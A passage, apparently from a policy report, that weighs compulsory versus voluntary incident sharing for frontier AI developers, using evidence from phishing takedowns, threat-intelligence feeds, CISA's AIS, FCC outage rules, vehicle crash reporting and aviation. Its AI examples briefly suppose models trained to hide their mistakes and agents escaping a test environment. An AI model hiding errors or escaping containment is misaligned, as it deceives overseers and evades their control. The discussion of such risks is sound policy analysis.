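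Companies hired by banks to remove phishing sites estimated that they did so within a few hours, but researchers measured average site lifetimes of a few days, according to the researchers' Light Blue Touchpaper post, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. Much of the difference came from sites that the responsible company didn't know about. Each company had between 50 and 100 banks as clients. More than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company hired to protect that bank, Tyler Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. In many cases a competitor already had the address.

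Moore and Clayton found that sites survived about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them. When the company learned of a site later than someone else did, the site survived two days longer on average, according to CircleID (2008).

A take-down company that finds a phishing page imitating a rival's client has no contract to remove it. Passing the address on would take little effort, but it would make the rival look better to the banks that both companies want as clients. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* explains Moore and Clayton's proposal that competitors swap their unchecked lists of suspected phishing pages, so that each could pick out the pages imitating its own clients. Moore tried to persuade the companies to share but failed.

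The same companies did give their lists to the researchers, so they were apparently willing to let an outsider see the data as long as it did not reach their competitors. Some competitors do exchange data directly. Anti-malware companies, for example, have swapped samples of malicious software with each other since the early 1990s, according to Virus Bulletin (2008).

Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Virus Bulletin reported this as losses that sharing could avoid, which is a stronger claim. The researchers called their model "rough and ready" in a post quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog (2008), and they based the figure on only two companies' lists. The measured delays are better evidence, but they come from comparing different sites rather than from an experiment, and the sites that a company missed may have been harder to remove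 for other reasons.

### What pooled warnings contain

Pooled warnings may contain little new information. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, security professionals set up the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community that published a free blocklist of malicious domains. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition had over 4,000 members but mostly collected information that industry sources already had.

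A strict quality check kept false alarms rare, but it also shifted the list of domains away from its original subject, COVID-19. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the domains ended up being related to it, according to *Helping hands*. Most of the rest were ordinary phishing and similar abuse, which other services already dealt with. Any check that relies on what others have already confirmed carries this risk, because the newest threats have the least confirmation.

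The small pandemic-related part of the coalition's list was more valuable, because existing services already detected only 25.1% of its domains when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the domains on the whole list. Roughly 10 to 27 of every 1,000 listed domains were both related to the pandemic and new to those services, and users had to take the whole list to get them.

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, studied a much larger collection of about 6.4 million distinct entries that ten public sources published between October 2014 and April 2023. All the entries used STIX, a standard machine-readable format for describing cyber threats. To judge speed, the researchers compared the entries with VirusTotal, a service that scans files and web addresses with many security products.

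About 72% of the web addresses appeared in the shared data no later than the day they reached VirusTotal. This is fast enough to help, even though many malicious sites last only a day. File signatures, which are short codes that identify a particular malicious program, arrived much later. Two of the sources listed the original sample of WannaCry, which locks a victim's files and demands a ransom, 96 and 109 days after its first detection. For Mirai, which hijacks internet-connected devices, the delays were 55 and 43 days. Later variants took an average of 10 to 50 days, depending on the program and the source. Two attacks can't establish a typical delay, but if anything, one would expect attacks this notorious to get faster attention.

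The entries also contained little explanation. STIX can describe attackers, their methods and how to respond, but more than 90% of the entries were indicators, mostly bare web addresses and file signatures. In the older version of STIX, only 3,482 of 3.8 million indicators came with a rule that security systems could use to detect the attack automatically. Of the entries meant to name an attacker, 19% gave the name of something else, such as a malicious program.

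Accuracy varied widely. Of the web addresses, 97% were flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's scanners, compared with only about half of the network addresses and 40% of the domain names. The rest weren't necessarily harmless, because scanners miss things and attackers often use a network address only briefly.

Jin and colleagues also found that web addresses were more reliable when the entry named its producer. VirusTotal's scanners flagged 99.8% of these, compared with 78% of the addresses from unnamed producers. They suggest that giving producers a reputation to protect would improve quality. This could be a problem for a forum that hides its members' names to encourage candour. However, nearly all the named entries came from one service, PhishTank, so the difference may only reflect the accuracy of PhishTank's entries.

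Jin and colleagues studied only public sources. They excluded 19 services that were closed to outsiders or charged for access, and some of those may circulate better material. They also did not track whether anyone used the shared data, so the study can't show how many attacks the data prevented.

### What makes members contribute

*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of MELANI-net, Switzerland's national ISAC. MELANI-net was a closed group, as an AI forum would probably be, and its 424 members were all senior managers responsible for the security of important organisations. The government vetted them before they joined, but membership was voluntary and no Swiss law required them to share anything. In late 2017, 262 of them answered the questionnaire, a response rate of 62%.

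The surveyed members valued sharing but did not do much of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the usefulness of sharing 4.1 on average and the frequency of their own sharing 2.7. Conversations in the group begin when members comment on each other's warnings. On average, members said they did this between "rarely" (less than 10% of the times they could have) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

Members who expected others to help them in return shared and responded more often. This fits the theory that repeated exchange can sustain itself. Members who found sharing laborious or slow did less of both, and the link was especially strong for responding. Those who trusted their colleagues' information to be useful volunteered more of their own. The researchers had also expected members to share in order to improve their standing in the group, but found no sign of this.

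Mermoud and colleagues warn against concluding that governments should make sharing compulsory. They think regulators would struggle to set suitable penalties, and that members might technically comply by sharing irrelevant, late or false information, much like the company in the earlier worked example that satisfies a mandate with two vague paragraphs. The researchers suspect that gentle encouragement would work better than coercion, but call this speculation.

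The survey can't settle the matter because it included nobody under a duty to share. It also relied on members' own accounts at a single point in time, so it is unclear whether trust leads people to share or sharing leads them to trust. The finding about effort is ambiguous as evidence against a mandate. Long compulsory forms would add to the work that already discourages members, but a legal duty might also lead companies to hire someone to do it.

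### Automated Indicator Sharing

The United States has run a much larger programme of voluntary exchange with government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, under a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share. Companies, federal agencies and other organisations use this free service to send each other threat indicators automatically. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited AIS repeatedly. The table shows figures from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

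| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Membership fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, despite a small recovery in the final year. The volume of data followed a different pattern because it depended on a few large contributors. In 2022, a federal partner that had shared about 9 million indicators left the programme. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes the departure to unspecified security concerns. In March 2024, a private cybersecurity platform joined and passed on data from its own customers. It supplied 89% of that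 year's entries in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

The yearly total adds the collections together, and the new platform put more than 4 million entries into each of the two large ones, so the 2024 total probably counts most of the platform's entries twice and overstates the increase. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, still higher than in 2023.

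According to The Record, the inspector general blamed the falling membership partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and retaining organisations that supply data. There were probably other causes too, because a lack of recruitment could explain slow growth but doesn't easily explain how AIS lost half its members between 2020 and 2021.

Fear of liability is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, because the 2015 law's protections remained in force while the number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. However, the figures cover only AIS, and some of the organisations that left may have continued to share by other means.

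Quality was a problem even at the peak. In an earlier audit covering 2019 and 2020, the inspector general found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA officials later said that the quantity of data bothered participants less than the difficulty of finding what applied to their own industry. Some avoided uncategorised data. CISA responded by adding a score to each indicator to help recipients decide which to trust.

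Government agencies were themselves reluctant to contribute. CISA officials told the auditors that some agencies shared only with other agencies, some didn't want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, and some thought they had nothing original to offer. In 2023, CISA sent 2,315 classified indicators to a small number of companies that run critical infrastructure. It sent none in 2024 because it had decided that the results did not justify the cost in technology and staff. Supporters of a forum with government members often hope that agencies will share this kind of secret intelligence with companies.

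It is hard to tell how useful AIS was to those who stayed. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and received ten replies, all from private organisations. They said they found the service useful, but people who answer such a request may well be more satisfied than those who ignore it. The data reaches more organisations than the membership figures show, because some participants are ISACs and some agencies receive the data indirectly. The service costs about $1 million a month to run.

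Other official reviews are more favourable. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that policies under the 2015 law had "positively contributed" to sharing. In the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the inspectors general of seven federal bodies found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. The report also noted that the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use AIS to receive information.

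These reviews mostly checked whether agencies followed the law, for example by removing personal details and classifying information correctly. To judge whether indicators were timely and adequate, DHS OIG examined 34 of the more than 11 million shared over two years. None of the reviews estimated how many attacks AIS stopped.

### Do central clearinghouses fail?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that the record of AIS discredits the whole idea of a government-run clearinghouse. A few weeks before the launch of Gold Eagle, it was responding to a White House plan for a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. It argues that such clearinghouses fail to provide timely information that people can act on, and that putting one between the discovery of a flaw and its repair would slow defenders down and give officials too much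 power.

The group prefers decentralised disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw deals directly with the people who can fix it. Its main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected security partners and operators. They used the model to find thousands of flaws in their own systems and repair them without going through a central office.

The audit figures are bad, and the Internet Governance Project reports them correctly, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. AIS had too few contributors and too little context, and it is not obvious that central organisation caused either problem. The public sources that Jin and colleagues studied had no single government operator, yet they too depended on a few large suppliers and mostly circulated indicators without context. The take-down companies had no central body, and phishing sites stayed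 online for days longer as a result.

Project Glasswing is not a close substitute for a forum either. Anthropic shared access to a tool, and the partners used it on systems they already had reason to protect. This does not show that Anthropic, or any other developer, would warn a competitor about an abuser or admit to a failure of its own. The project was also centralised in that Anthropic chose who could take part. The Internet Governance Project itself says this club-like structure needs to change.

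The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA launched in 2021, would be a closer comparison. Companies and agencies use it to plan their defences together as well as to exchange data. DHS OIG mentioned it as one of the channels through which CISA distributes bulletins, but did not evaluate it. The failures of AIS provide little evidence about whether a forum of this kind works.

A legal duty would have helped AIS with membership. CISA had to recruit from a huge number of organisations that could ignore it, whereas a law covering frontier developers could bring in nearly all of them at once. A compulsory forum might still depend on one or two large developers for most of its reports, but those developers could not leave just because they had lost interest.

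A duty to disclose could also bring in more data, if someone can tell when a company withholds it. This may be fairly easy for simple lists of addresses. Moore and Clayton found the gaps in two companies' knowledge by comparing their lists, and a regulator could do the same. But the regulator would need the companies' internal lists, and a company that withheld an address from the forum could also withhold it from the regulator.

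Context is harder to obtain by law, because an inspector can't easily tell a careful answer from a lazy one. A duty to share that applied only to companies would also not stop agencies from withholding information.

### Network addresses and accounts of model behaviour

Most of these measurements concern threat indicators. An AI forum would handle some very similar information, such as a banned user's payment card or network address. The evidence suggests that competitors can share this kind of information quickly, that doing so is valuable, and that companies sometimes refuse even when it would cost them almost nothing.

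No service can check a report of a model's behavior in seconds, the way VirusTotal can check a suspicious file. If a developer warns that a training method leads models to hide their mistakes, a competitor needs to know what the method was, how the developer tested for the problem and how often it appeared. The competitor then has to repeat the test on its own models, which may behave differently. Explaining all this might also reveal how the developer trains its models.

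STIX is a standard format for sharing richer descriptions, with separate fields for attackers and methods, but contributors in the STIX data seldom used these fields properly. In the newer version, 98% of the indicators that mentioned a method of attack did so only in free text, where software cannot easily find it. AI developers would probably have even more trouble fitting a model's behaviour into fixed categories, since they have less experience of describing it.

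Timing matters less for accounts of model behaviour than for signatures of malicious programs. Jin and colleagues cite research in which 54% of malicious programs were active for only 24 hours, so a monthly meeting would be far too slow to share their signatures. A weakness in a training method may remain relevant for as long as developers use that method. A forum could reasonably send out network addresses automatically, within minutes, and leave accounts of model behaviour to people who have time to question each other.

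The Swiss group already divided its work in a similar way. A member posted a short warning on the message board, others replied if it concerned them, and those who wanted the details met in person, sometimes over lunch. Each member decided whom to meet and how much to tell them. A law could require AI developers to post warnings and attend meetings, but it would have much less control over what they told each other there.

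## Industries where voluntary reporting became compulsory

In a few industries, regulators first asked companies for reports and later required them. These cases are the closest thing to a test of compulsory reporting, but they are all imperfect. Regulators usually changed other rules at the same time, and most counted reports more carefully than they measured harm. The best evidence comes from American telephone networks, where for about four years some companies had to report their failures while others were only invited to.

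### Telephone outages under two sets of rules

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered landline companies to report serious outages in 1992. Failures had been getting worse since 1988, and on 26 June 1991 networks on the East and West coasts broke down at the same time. The rule covered any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and could affect 50,000 customers. An advisory council of industry leaders then recommended lowering the threshold to 30,000 customers. Companies began using the lower figure in June 1992, two years before the FCC revised its rules, according to the *Network Reliability Steering Committee 2008-2009 Biennial Report* (2010) from ATIS, an industry standards body.

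For each outage, the company had to explain the root cause and assess whether any of the industry's recommended best practices would have helped. Anyone could read the reports. Engineers from competing companies met in the Network Reliability Steering Committee, which looked for trends in the reports and circulated new reports to the industry almost as soon as they arrived. This comes close to a compulsory forum, but the law required only the reports. Companies chose whether to join the committee and whether to follow its advice.

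Mobile and satellite companies did not have to report outages. Between 1999 and 2003, the FCC had its advisory council run trials of voluntary reporting for them, and fewer than three dozen companies enrolled. In the later phase, organisers asked 28 companies to submit an outage report each month or confirm that they had nothing to report. On average, 17.5 companies replied, or 63%. The response rate reached 82% in the third quarter of 2003, then fell to 69% in the fourth. The FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004), which proposed a new rule, gives these figures and adds that important fields were blank in most reports.

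A group representing business customers complained that it couldn't even tell from the reports whether an outage involved mobile or satellite service, and called the trial a failure as a way of collecting data.

When the FCC adopted the final rule in August 2004, it pointed out that the companies had helped design the trial to keep their information confidential, so fear of exposure doesn't easily explain these results. This counts against the theory that companies will share freely once the risk is gone, although a promise of confidentiality is weaker than legal immunity. The cities that supported the rule, led by New York, blamed free riding and the wish to avoid bad publicity.

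The industry proposed another voluntary scheme instead. Its supporters said that mobile companies were already taking part and that competition gave them every reason to keep their networks running. Several said the FCC was already receiving the scheme's reports. The FCC replied that it had received none, and that when one of its staff tried to attend a meeting, the organisers asked them to leave.

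The FCC also calculated that the 33 telecommunications companies linked to the scheme or its sister committees made up less than 1% of the 4,748 interstate carriers. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of those carriers were small and the FCC itself expected small companies to have reportable outages very rarely. A voluntary scheme that included all the big companies could have covered most customers. The FCC's better argument was that nobody could show which of the 33 were filing reports, or whether the reports were any good.

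### Did the reports teach anyone anything?

Opponents of the rule also said that the industry had learned little from compulsory reports. CTIA, the mobile industry's association, claimed that less than 5% of best practices came from those reports.

The FCC answered with examples. When compulsory reports showed increasing damage to cables, a team of industry experts added 29 best practices to the existing 26. Another team studied outages caused by mistakes in following procedures and wrote 26 more. A third, on faults in network timing, added three. Those 58 would be about 7% of the 777 best practices on the list in 2004, so CTIA's figure looks too low even before counting the original 175, which drew partly on compulsory reports. The FCC knew of no new or revised best practice that came from the voluntary trials for mobile networks.

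This is unusually direct evidence that rivals learned from compulsory reports, but it comes from a regulator defending its own rule. The comparison with mobile companies also has a weakness, since 723 of the 729 best practices that applied to mobile networks had originally been written for landlines. The trials may have produced nothing new partly because mobile companies already had so many practices to draw on. The FCC thought using landline advice was itself a problem, because without mobile outage reports nobody could check whether the advice worked on mobile networks.

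### More reports, fewer readers

The 2004 rule extended the duty to mobile, satellite and other companies. It also changed the definition of a serious outage. The old rule did not require companies to report a failure affecting fewer than 30,000 customers, however long it lasted, and a corporation with thousands of telephones might count as one customer. Under the new rule, a company had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and reached 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. An outage affecting 30,000 users for half an hour would meet that threshold. The company had two hours to send a short notice, 72 hours to send a fuller report and 30 days to send a final one.

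Before the rule, companies reported about 200 outages a year, and its official summary, the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), expected only "a few more". The number rose substantially, according to ATIS. The FCC's *Amendments to the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* later estimated 15,783 filings from 1,100 companies. One outage can require three filings, so this might represent only about 5,300 outages. Most of the increase is little evidence that companies became more candid, because the rule covered more companies and more kinds of failure, and the earlier 200 reports were already compulsory.

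The same rule ended public access to the reports. The Department of Homeland Security feared that terrorists could use them to find weak points, and landline companies said competitors had used them in marketing campaigns. Homeland Security would receive every report immediately, and the committee of engineers would get guidance based on the FCC's analysis, with sensitive details removed.

Six months earlier, the FCC had written that the industry's learning "would likely not have been possible or so successful" without reports that were compulsory and open. After the new rule took effect in 2005, the government received compulsory reports, but the committee, the competitors' own forum, could no longer see all of them. It again relied mainly on data that its members volunteered, which ATIS considered sufficient for statistical purposes.

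FCC data had suggested that mobile outage reports were rising by about 4% a month. According to the committee's findings, four national mobile companies pooled their own reports up to May 2009 and found no significant overall increase, though outages from some causes, such as power failures, had become more common. The two sets of figures covered different periods and companies, so both could be right, but an outsider couldn't easily check.

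Compulsory reports had quality problems too. Eight companies and a supplier studied failures of high-capacity lines between 2005 and 2007. In the main categories, about 70% of the entries for the detailed cause were "other". Of all the outages, 17% were in a neighbouring company's network, so two companies might have reported the same failure. The FCC added a box to the form to identify such duplicates. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2016) explains that minor incidents had swelled the data for a decade before the agency changed one of the reporting thresholds in 2016.

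### The fall in lost emergency calls

The best evidence that outage reporting reduced harm concerns calls to 911, the American emergency number. According to the FCC's *Extension of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012), staff combined the reports from all companies, told the committee which kinds of outage were rising significantly, and sometimes asked it to set up a team. Landline outages jumped in 2008. The FCC says it worked with the committee to reverse the trend, and that the estimated number of 911 calls lost to these outages fell by more than 40% in one six-month period in 2008–2009.

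That is a large and important improvement, but the FCC had no comparison group, and outages had just spiked, so some fall would be expected anyway. The timing also makes the committee's effect less clear. In the data that four landline companies gave the committee, outage reports were still rising through December 2008, mostly because of damaged cables. The committee published its bulletin on landline outages in October 2009, after at least half of the six months in question had passed, though the companies could have acted earlier on what they learned in meetings. The bulletin's advice was mostly a reminder of existing best practices, such as checking cable maps before anyone digs.

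The FCC also acted without the committee. It contacted companies whose outages were increasing, and some of them made large improvements to their networks. In 2010, FCC staff noticed that a few causes explained many 911 failures and that known practices would fix each cause, so the agency published a notice urging companies to adopt those practices. However, when the committee studied a rise in outage reports from internet telephone services in 2017, it found no single cause that companies could act on, according to ATIS.

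Those internet telephone companies became subject to the reporting duty in 2012. They too had asked for a voluntary system, but the FCC answered that "competitive friction" made companies reluctant to describe their own failures. The FCC already ran a voluntary system for disasters, which it justified by saying that hurricanes and similar emergencies tended to make companies cooperate, a distinction that did not last.

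By 2024 the FCC no longer thought its disaster reporting system should be voluntary. The system, which had been voluntary since 2007, asked companies to report each day which parts of their networks were working. According to Communications Daily (2024), the FCC said that companies were choosing not to file, which left gaps in the information that hampered emergency response. An association of small cable companies objected that compulsory reporting would divert staff from repairs.

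Daily disaster reports became compulsory in February 2025. Fifteen months later, the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026) replaced as many as ten worksheets with a single form, dropped the final report and let companies confirm with one click that nothing had changed. It also exempted companies that don't run their own networks. The small companies were right about the paperwork, but it became urgent enough to fix only once reporting was compulsory. It is too early to say whether compulsory reporting has helped restore telephone service sooner.

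### Crashes of automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a voluntary programme for automated vehicles in June 2020. Nine companies and eight states initially agreed to share information about where and how they were testing. The public could look up test sites on a map, but the programme did not systematically collect data on crashes.

A year later, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, to report crashes (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). The order covered self-driving vehicles and ordinary cars with driver-assistance features, such as systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The First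 Amended Standing General Order (NHTSA, 2021) replaced the original that August without changing its substance.

NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems over roughly ten months. This was far more than regulators had known about. But because the voluntary programme had not covered crashes, nobody knows how many a voluntary crash database would have missed.

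Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes. It had many such cars on the road, and they send data back to the company automatically. A manufacturer without this data may learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint or a lawyer's letter. A duty to report what a company knows therefore falls most heavily on the companies that monitor most closely, and the same would be true of AI developers.

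NHTSA also did not know how many miles each system had driven, so a rise in reports could mean that the systems were more dangerous or that more cars were using them. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed the required report with NHTSA but left out the dragging, the fact that regulators and competitors most needed. It agreed to pay $1.5 million in a 2024 settlement. NHTSA could discover the omission because the car had recorded video and other agencies were investigating. The results of the economic models depend heavily on the chance of discovery, and a crash on a city street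 is much harder to hide than a private conversation with a chatbot.

NHTSA publishes much of the crash data, so rivals can read it. Companies may ask the agency to withhold the written account of a crash, and some do. NHTSA has used the reports to open investigations, some of which ended in recalls. The companies have no committee like the telephone engineers' where competitors study the crashes together.

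NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025 as part of a plan to speed up the development of automated vehicles. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the aim as a more streamlined reporting process. The Third Amended Standing General Order (NHTSA, 2025) gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and it no longer required them to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle was towed. Any later fall in the number of reports could therefore come from the new rules. It remains unknown whether the original order made the roads safer.

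### Offshore oil keeps both systems

Regulators can combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. In American offshore drilling, the same office runs a compulsory scheme for equipment failures and a voluntary one for near misses.

In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, had failed. Rules adopted in 2016 required companies to report failures of this kind of equipment, investigate the cause and share the results with the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then fix a faulty design for every customer, which a company that only owns the equipment can't do.

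The reports go to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which has no power to punish drilling companies. A federal confidentiality law stops the bureau from giving identifiable reports to the offshore safety regulator for use in enforcement. The bureau's voluntary scheme, called SafeOCS like the compulsory one, offers the same protection to companies and workers who report near misses.

This separation fits the general pattern described in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviewed reporting in nine other industries. It found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because companies hesitate to send candid reports to an agency that might fine them. A regulator that wants both may therefore need a separate system for each.

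In offshore oil, a compulsory scheme and a voluntary one run side by side. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that this will work in AI unless the compulsory triggers are narrow. The offshore triggers are narrow, because the duty covers failures of specified equipment. The bureau also compares the number of failures with how long the equipment was in use, so it can calculate a failure rate, which the vehicle data do not allow. It has not shown that reporting reduced the risk of another blowout. That would be hard to show, because drilling companies also faced new equipment standards and inspections after 2010, and disasters on that scale are too rare for a change to be visible within a few years.

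### Singapore's banks and the customer who moves on

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, built a system for competitors to warn each other about people, while the other regulators mainly collected reports about accidents. Singapore's system is therefore the closest parallel to an AI forum that shares details of abusers.

A criminal whose bank becomes suspicious can open an account elsewhere, and confidentiality rules used to make it hard for the first bank to warn the second. In April 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and six large banks launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing information about customers who show several signs of financial crime. It initially covered three problems: the misuse of companies to hide money, the abuse of trade finance, and payments for weapons of mass destruction. A bank can ask another for information, offer it unprompted,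 or put out an alert about a customer.

The law protects a bank that shares information in good faith. A bank that receives a warning through the platform must not drop a customer solely because of it. It must first make its own assessment and let the customer respond. These limits would matter in AI too, because one company's mistaken ban could otherwise shut an innocent researcher out of every major model.

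Sharing was voluntary at the launch, but the authority said it would later make it compulsory in higher-risk cases and extend the platform to more banks. Because the authority had announced this plan years before the platform existed, the move to compulsion is not evidence that voluntary sharing failed, whereas the FCC's 2004 decision was. There seems to be no public figure for how many suspicious customers the six banks failed to share information about. Unless the authority collects that figure before the change, it will be hard to tell how much compulsion increases sharing.

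### Breach notification and identity theft

American data breach laws provide the best measurement of harm. They require a company that loses people's personal information to tell those people. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states passed similar laws over the next few years.

Because states passed breach disclosure laws at different times, researchers could compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Suppose complaints rise by 10% in a state that has just passed a law and by 16% over the same period in states without one. The researchers would attribute the six-point difference to the law. This comparison removes trends common to all the states and permanent differences between them, such as one state having more fraud to begin with.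 Something else that changed in the same states at the same time as the law could still distort the result.

The study estimated that breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Earlier versions of the study, with fewer years of data, had found little or no effect, so the result is somewhat fragile. The estimate may also understate the laws' effect, because a letter about a breach may prompt people to notice and report thefts they would have missed.

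A modest effect is plausible, since many identity thefts don't begin with a company's breach, and many people ignore the letters. People who received a letter could watch their accounts or block new credit, and companies could protect their data better to avoid having to send thousands of letters. Neither response requires competitors to learn from each other, so the study supports compulsory disclosure more than it supports a forum. It also suggests that a report reduces harm most directly when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as the hospitals when a man is using a chatbot to break into their networks.

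### What each duty changed

| Case | Number of reports | Completeness | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone outages | Rose sharply, partly because the definition widened | Much better than the voluntary trials | Mixed, with many vague causes | Fewer lost 911 calls, but no comparison group |
| Network status in disasters | Compulsory since 2025 | Probably better | Form simplified in 2026 | Unknown |
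| Automated vehicles | Rose from almost none | Depends on what each company can detect | Uneven, with at least one serious omission | Unknown |
| Offshore equipment | New compulsory supply | Unclear | Companies must investigate causes | Unknown |
| COSMIC | Voluntary at launch | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unknown |
| Breach notification | Many more notices to the public | Unclear | Little studied | About 6% less breach-related identity theft |

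Compulsory reporting produced more reports wherever regulators tried it and counted them. For automated vehicles, that increase is the only established effect. Only the telephone case allows a direct comparison of completeness, and compulsory reporting was clearly more complete than voluntary reporting. The evidence that compulsion improves quality is weaker, because companies required to report still wrote "other" or left out the worst part of what happened.

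The telephone case also helps separate the effect of a duty to report from the effect of having an expert committee. During the trials of 1999–2003, landline and mobile companies had access to the same kind of expert bodies, but only landline companies had to report. The experts wrote new advice based on the landline reports but apparently none based on the voluntary mobile reports, which gave them too little to study.

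The committee's contribution is harder to identify. NHTSA obtained recalls with a reporting duty and no committee, and the FCC sometimes fixed problems by phoning a single company. After losing access to the full set of reports in 2005, the committee still issued 19 new best practices in 2008 and 2009 and drew attention to more than 50 old ones. Nobody has compared similar companies under the same duty with and without such a committee. The cable teams' work suggests that engineers from rival companies can decide how to respond to a trend once a regulator has found it, and a regulator may lack the practical knowledge to do that alone.

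The committee had another reason to be useful, since it gives the FCC information to help minimise the number of new rules, according to ATIS's *NRSC* page. Its members volunteered their data knowing that the FCC already had the reports and could impose more duties if outages kept rising. The committee worked alongside a compulsory system, so it is not a fair sample of how companies behave when reporting is entirely voluntary.

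Because hundreds of telephone companies filed reports, the FCC could also give the committee combined figures without revealing whose cable had broken. Anonymity would be harder to protect with only five or six frontier AI developers. If an agency reported that an unnamed developer's agents had escaped from a test environment, the other developers could probably guess which one it was, and the details that would help them prevent a similar escape would make guessing easier.

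## Aviation, nuclear power and hospitals: long records of safety reporting

For decades, competing airlines have told each other about mistakes that nearly killed people, and nuclear power companies do the same. Each industry started sharing these reports after a disaster that a warning from another company might have prevented. Hospitals also collect safety reports, but those reports miss most harm to patients.

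### How aviation divides the work

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an unclear instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, an inquiry into the crash exposed this lack of sharing, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a reporting programme.

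American aviation now divides the work between several bodies, and only the first row of the table involves a compulsory report.

| Channel | Who contributes | Compulsory? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notification | Aircraft operators | Yes | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and publishes its findings |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else | No | NASA removes names and alerts the FAA and others to hazards |
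| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Airlines and other operators | No | Analysts look for patterns across companies |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA | No | Members agree on fixes |

The FAA launched its reporting programme in April 1975 and by August had arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to handle the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and keeps no copy of it. The FAA may not ask for the report or use it to punish anyone, but NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

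Reporting a mistake can also protect a pilot from penalties, which gives pilots a selfish reason to do it. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection applies only if the mistake was accidental, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has found no other violation in the previous five years.

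The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which began in October 2007, combines individual pilots' reports with radar tracks and the data that aircraft record automatically. Airlines keep their data on their own servers with identifying details removed, and a research centre run by the MITRE Corporation analyses it. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes MITRE as a trusted intermediary between the airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

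ASIAS grew from seven airlines to 22 in less than two years. One attraction was that only members could see its studies or compare their own rates of problems, such as badly flown approaches, with the group average. This discouraged free riding, because an airline can't produce the group average by itself. Winning the airlines' trust meant showing FAA inspectors less. As late as 2021, the inspectors who oversaw individual airlines had no access to ASIAS's national trends, which could have helped them decide where to look.

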